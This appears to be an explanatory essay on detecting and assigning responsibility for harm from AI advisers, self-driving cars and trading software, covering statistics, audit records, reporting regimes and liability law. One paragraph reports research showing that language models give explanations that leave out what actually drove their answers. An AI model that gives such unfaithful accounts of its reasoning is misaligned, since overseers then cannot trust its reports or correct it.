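Suppose 30% of patients with a certain cancer get worse within a year on the usual treatment, and a faulty adviser raises this to 33%. A hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It needs this many patients treated with the adviser, and as many treated without it:

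n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.33 × 0.67) ÷ (0.33 − 0.30)² ≈ 3,760

The first bracket reflects the two chances the hospital chose, the second measures how much the results vary by luck, and the last is the size of the rise. By the time the hospital has enough patients, the adviser will have harmed about 113 of them.

If a car did harm as often, people would notice much sooner. At the American rate of 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, a ten-mile trip has about one chance in 48,000 of ending in a crash. If a software fault caused a crash on three trips in every 100, there would be a 95% chance of at least one crash in 100 trips, and few people would blame bad luck. The hospital needs about 7,500 patients to detect the same amount of harm.

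Counting crashes is also a slow way to detect a small increase in the crash rate. If a fleet crashed 10% more often than human drivers, it would have to cover about 385 million miles to give the same 80% chance of detecting the difference. But investigators can learn a lot from a single crash, as they did in Tempe and San Francisco.

A hospital with good records can take a similar shortcut. The average rise of three points might come entirely from the 5% of patients who are bleeding, whose risk goes from 30% to 90% because the adviser recommends a drug that is dangerous for them. If researchers can identify those patients, comparing about a dozen treated with the adviser and a dozen treated without it would probably be enough to detect the harm. But someone has to suspect the drug first, and the comparison will be misleading if doctors used the adviser mainly for their sickest patients.

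### What a usable record holds

For each recommendation, an investigator needs to know five things:

- **The input**, exactly as the software received it. This shows whether the software misread a test result or never had it.
- **The version**, including the settings and any rules in force that day.
- **The recommendation**, with the alternatives and confidence scores.
- **What the person saw.** At Citigroup, a log that said only "warnings displayed" would have been misleading, because most of the warnings were out of sight.
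- **What the person did**, how long they took and, if they rejected the advice, why.

Somebody also has to add the outcome to the record later, and it may not be known for years. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. A cancer can return long after that, so a hospital should keep its records for longer. A household may reasonably want its voice assistant's records deleted sooner, since a complete record would include private conversations.

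The Defense Science Board called for an "immutable, comprehensible record" of a system's reasoning. The record needs to be immutable because the company that keeps it may have to pay for the harm, and so have a reason to alter it. Engineers can prevent this by storing copies where nobody can edit them.

It is hard to record why a neural network made a particular decision. A full copy of its internal numbers would be unreadable, and a language model's own explanation may be wrong. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models example questions arranged so that the answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern. An investigator can get better evidence by running the saved version of a system again with one fact changed. If a medical expert system still recommends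 a drug after somebody adds "severe bleeding" to the patient's record, it probably isn't taking the bleeding into account.

This only works if the saved version is the one that gave the advice. The Board warned that systems that learn in use will "outgrow their initial verification and validation", meaning the tests they passed before release. It suggested giving the people who work with such a system a history of its training, like a soldier's service record. It also described the simpler option of turning off learning while the system is in use. A hospital that allows learning should save a copy of the system at every change and rerun a fixed set of test cases on it.

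### Who has to report what

| Regime | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crash reports for automated vehicles | A crash with the software engaged in the last 30 seconds, if someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag opens, the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or a vehicle needs towing. Many lesser crashes also count | Five days after the company learns of it, or the 15th of the next month for lesser crashes | The road safety regulator, NHTSA | Monthly data files, without personal details and some business information |
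| US medical-device reports | A device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could do so if repeated | 30 days for makers, or 5 working days if the danger is urgent; 10 working days for hospitals | The FDA, though hospitals normally report injuries to the maker | A searchable database, with patients' details removed |
| EU trading records | Every completed trade, harmful or not | The end of the next working day | The national financial regulator | No individual reports |
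| EU AI Act incident reports | A high-risk system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident | The national authority | The Act doesn't require publication |

Three of the four regimes depend on somebody noticing harm and connecting it with the machine, but the trading rules don't. A European high-frequency firm has to keep a record of every order for five years, including cancelled ones, and its trade reports identify the algorithm that made the decision. Regulators can therefore search for problems that nobody noticed at the time. The same approach would suit medical expert systems, although patients' records need more protection than share orders.

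#### Crash reports

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that companies will report about 5,425 crashes a year involving automated driving and 3,704 involving driver assistance. The agency doesn't collect mileage with the reports, so the totals can't show whose cars are safest. It describes the scheme as an early warning of defects and asks for reports before a company has verified what happened. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* explains that in 2025 the agency extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five.

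Even crashes can go uncounted because, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the maker of a driver-assistance system may not learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. A company with better data links to its cars can therefore appear to have more crashes than its rivals.

Cars can also do harm without hitting anything. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that in July NHTSA warned developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, including by blocking ambulances. A patient who reaches hospital late may do worse, but the crash-reporting scheme wouldn't normally record this, because it doesn't require reports of incidents without an impact. The regulator may therefore miss the harm, much as a hospital with a bad adviser may.

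#### The AI Act's uncertain start

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers harm that a system leads to "directly or indirectly". That should include harm to a patient whose doctor followed a system's wrong diagnosis. The maker has the main duty to report. If the organisation using the system can't reach the maker, for instance because the maker hasn't replied within 24 hours, the duty passes to that organisation, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. The authority then has seven days to act.

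The duty's start date is less clear. The incident article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect a few days earlier postponed the core rules on high-risk systems. Under the amended *Article 113*, those rules apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national assessment bodies.

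The Act's postponed part includes the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, but not the article on incident reporting. The reporting duty may therefore be in force without yet applying to any system. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, guidance from a Slovenian regulator, gives the two later dates for high-risk obligations in general. A cautious supplier can start reporting now, since it will need the procedure anyway.

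#### Voice assistants and military software

No regime in the table was written for voice assistants. An ordinary assistant isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list, although the Act may cover its underlying language model. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office (European Commission, 2025). act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines of 2 to 15 days for events such as deaths, cyberattacks and serious harm to health. A minor error, such as ordering the wrong groceries, would probably not qualify as a serious incident even if it happened in a million homes.

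American companies must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours if they learn of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. This requirement plainly covers a speaker that catches fire, but it is much less certain whether it covers one that suggests touching a coin to a live plug.

Reporting rules cover military decision software even less. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, and Directive 3000.09 deals with the design and approval of weapons rather than public reports of bad advice. US forces must report possible violations of the law of war up the chain of command, but this duty depends on what happened in the attack, not on whether software contributed. If an officer rejects a wrong target suggested by the software, there may be nothing to report, although a record of such near misses would be some of the best evidence about the software.

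### Who pays when software only advises

In most legal systems, a doctor who follows bad advice from software is judged like any other doctor, by whether a reasonable colleague would have done the same. The hospital may also be liable, as the doctor's employer or because it chose or maintained the software carelessly. In the United States, the maker of a drug or device can often defend itself by showing that it gave the doctor proper warnings. Software makers are likely to try the same defence.

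In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to act as jurors in an imaginary case where a patient came to harm. When the software had recommended standard treatment, jurors judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than doctors who rejected it. When it had recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice gave no similar protection. Real juries may behave differently, but if doctors expect these verdicts, they have another reason to follow the software's advice.

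A company that offers advice directly to the public has no professional in between to share the blame. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

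Compensation for military mistakes is usually a political matter. Families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that helped build the Aegis system. A US appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because the law bars such suits over combat. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million in a settlement with Iran, without admitting legal liability.

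### Who pays when software acts

A trading firm is responsible for the orders its programs send. Under the SEC's market access rule, Knight Capital was responsible for its router's trades even though no employee had chosen them. If a supplier wrote the faulty code, the firm can try to recover its losses from the supplier, but software contracts often cap the amount.

Knowledge of a mistake is harder to establish when a program makes the deal. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, led to trades with the market maker B2C2 at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades and argued that B2C2 must have known the price was a mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled against Quoine in 2020. Because B2C2's program followed fixed rules, the court looked at what its programmer had known when he wrote it. That reasoning will be much harder to apply to a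 program that learned its own strategy.

Someone whose voice assistant buys the wrong thing has some legal protection. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets people cancel an order they placed by mistake through a company's software if they act promptly and the software gave them no chance to correct the error. This gives shops a reason to offer a confirmation step or an undo button. The Act covers mistakes by the customer, but it is less clear who bears the loss when the customer spoke correctly and the assistant misheard.

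### How Britain treats the person in the driving seat

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 differs greatly from the law on medical advice. The government can authorise a car as self-driving, and a named company then becomes responsible for how it drives. While the software is in control, the person in the seat can't normally be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving. They still have to insure the car, and they become responsible for the driving again if the car signals them to take over and the time allowed runs out. Under an earlier law, the insurer pays injured people first and can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault. The government says it aims to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

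This works because the car can record who was in control at each moment. When a doctor reads a recommendation and then prescribes, there is no handover to record, because the machine's advice becomes part of the doctor's own judgement. The closest medical equivalent is the eye-screening software that refers patients without a doctor's review. Its maker carries malpractice insurance and has said it accepts liability for the software's diagnoses. Other companies that want to remove the doctor's review could reasonably be asked to do the same.

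### Europe's new rules for makers

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether it comes on a device or over the internet, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. They must still show that the software was defective and caused the harm. That is difficult if they can't see how the software works, so a court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes a defect. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

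The Directive also deals with the Board's worry about learning systems. A maker can be liable for a defect that appears after the sale through an update, a missing security fix or something the software learned, if the maker still controls the software. The maker can't avoid liability just by showing that the product passed its tests on the day of release.

The Directive has two important gaps. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help an investor who sold at a bad price during a flash crash. Information in itself also doesn't count as a product. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's highest court ruled that an Austrian newspaper wasn't liable as the maker of a defective product for a health column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. If a medical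 app gave the same advice, the patient would argue that the software was defective, and the maker would argue that only the information was wrong. The patient seems to have the better case, but courts still have to decide.

The AI Act also requires human oversight. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that a person can understand their limits, resist automation bias, reject their output and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. These duties are among the postponed rules, so they won't cover most medical AI until August 2028. They don't set a minimum time for a review or a minimum share of errors the reviewer must catch.

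### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that a human supervisor can end up protecting a machine's owner, much as the part of a car that collapses in a crash protects the people inside. The operator closest to the accident takes the blame, although other people designed the system and decided how much the operator could see or change. Ben Green reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people often can't do the checking these policies require, and that the promise of a check can make it easier to justify using a flawed system.

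The aftermath of the Tempe crash fits much of Elish's argument. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had left her with too little help from the machine, but she had some control, since she could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe by watching the road.

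The usual reply to Elish and Green is that somebody has to remain answerable. If an officer could blame the software for every bad strike, nobody would have much reason to question the targets it chose, and the victims' families would have no one to hold to account. A company can pay compensation, but it can't go to prison or feel personally responsible for a death. Military law in particular relies on individuals who know they may have to explain an order.

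That is a good argument for having a responsible person, but not necessarily for choosing whoever clicked "approve". Reviewers can fairly answer for mistakes they had the time, information and authority to catch. The people who set the workload, chose the display or connected the software should answer for the rest. If a headquarters gives four reviewers 120 targets an hour, and each target needs eight minutes, the commander who accepted this workload has decided that most targets won't get a proper check. The record should therefore include the staffing decision and the name of the person who made it.
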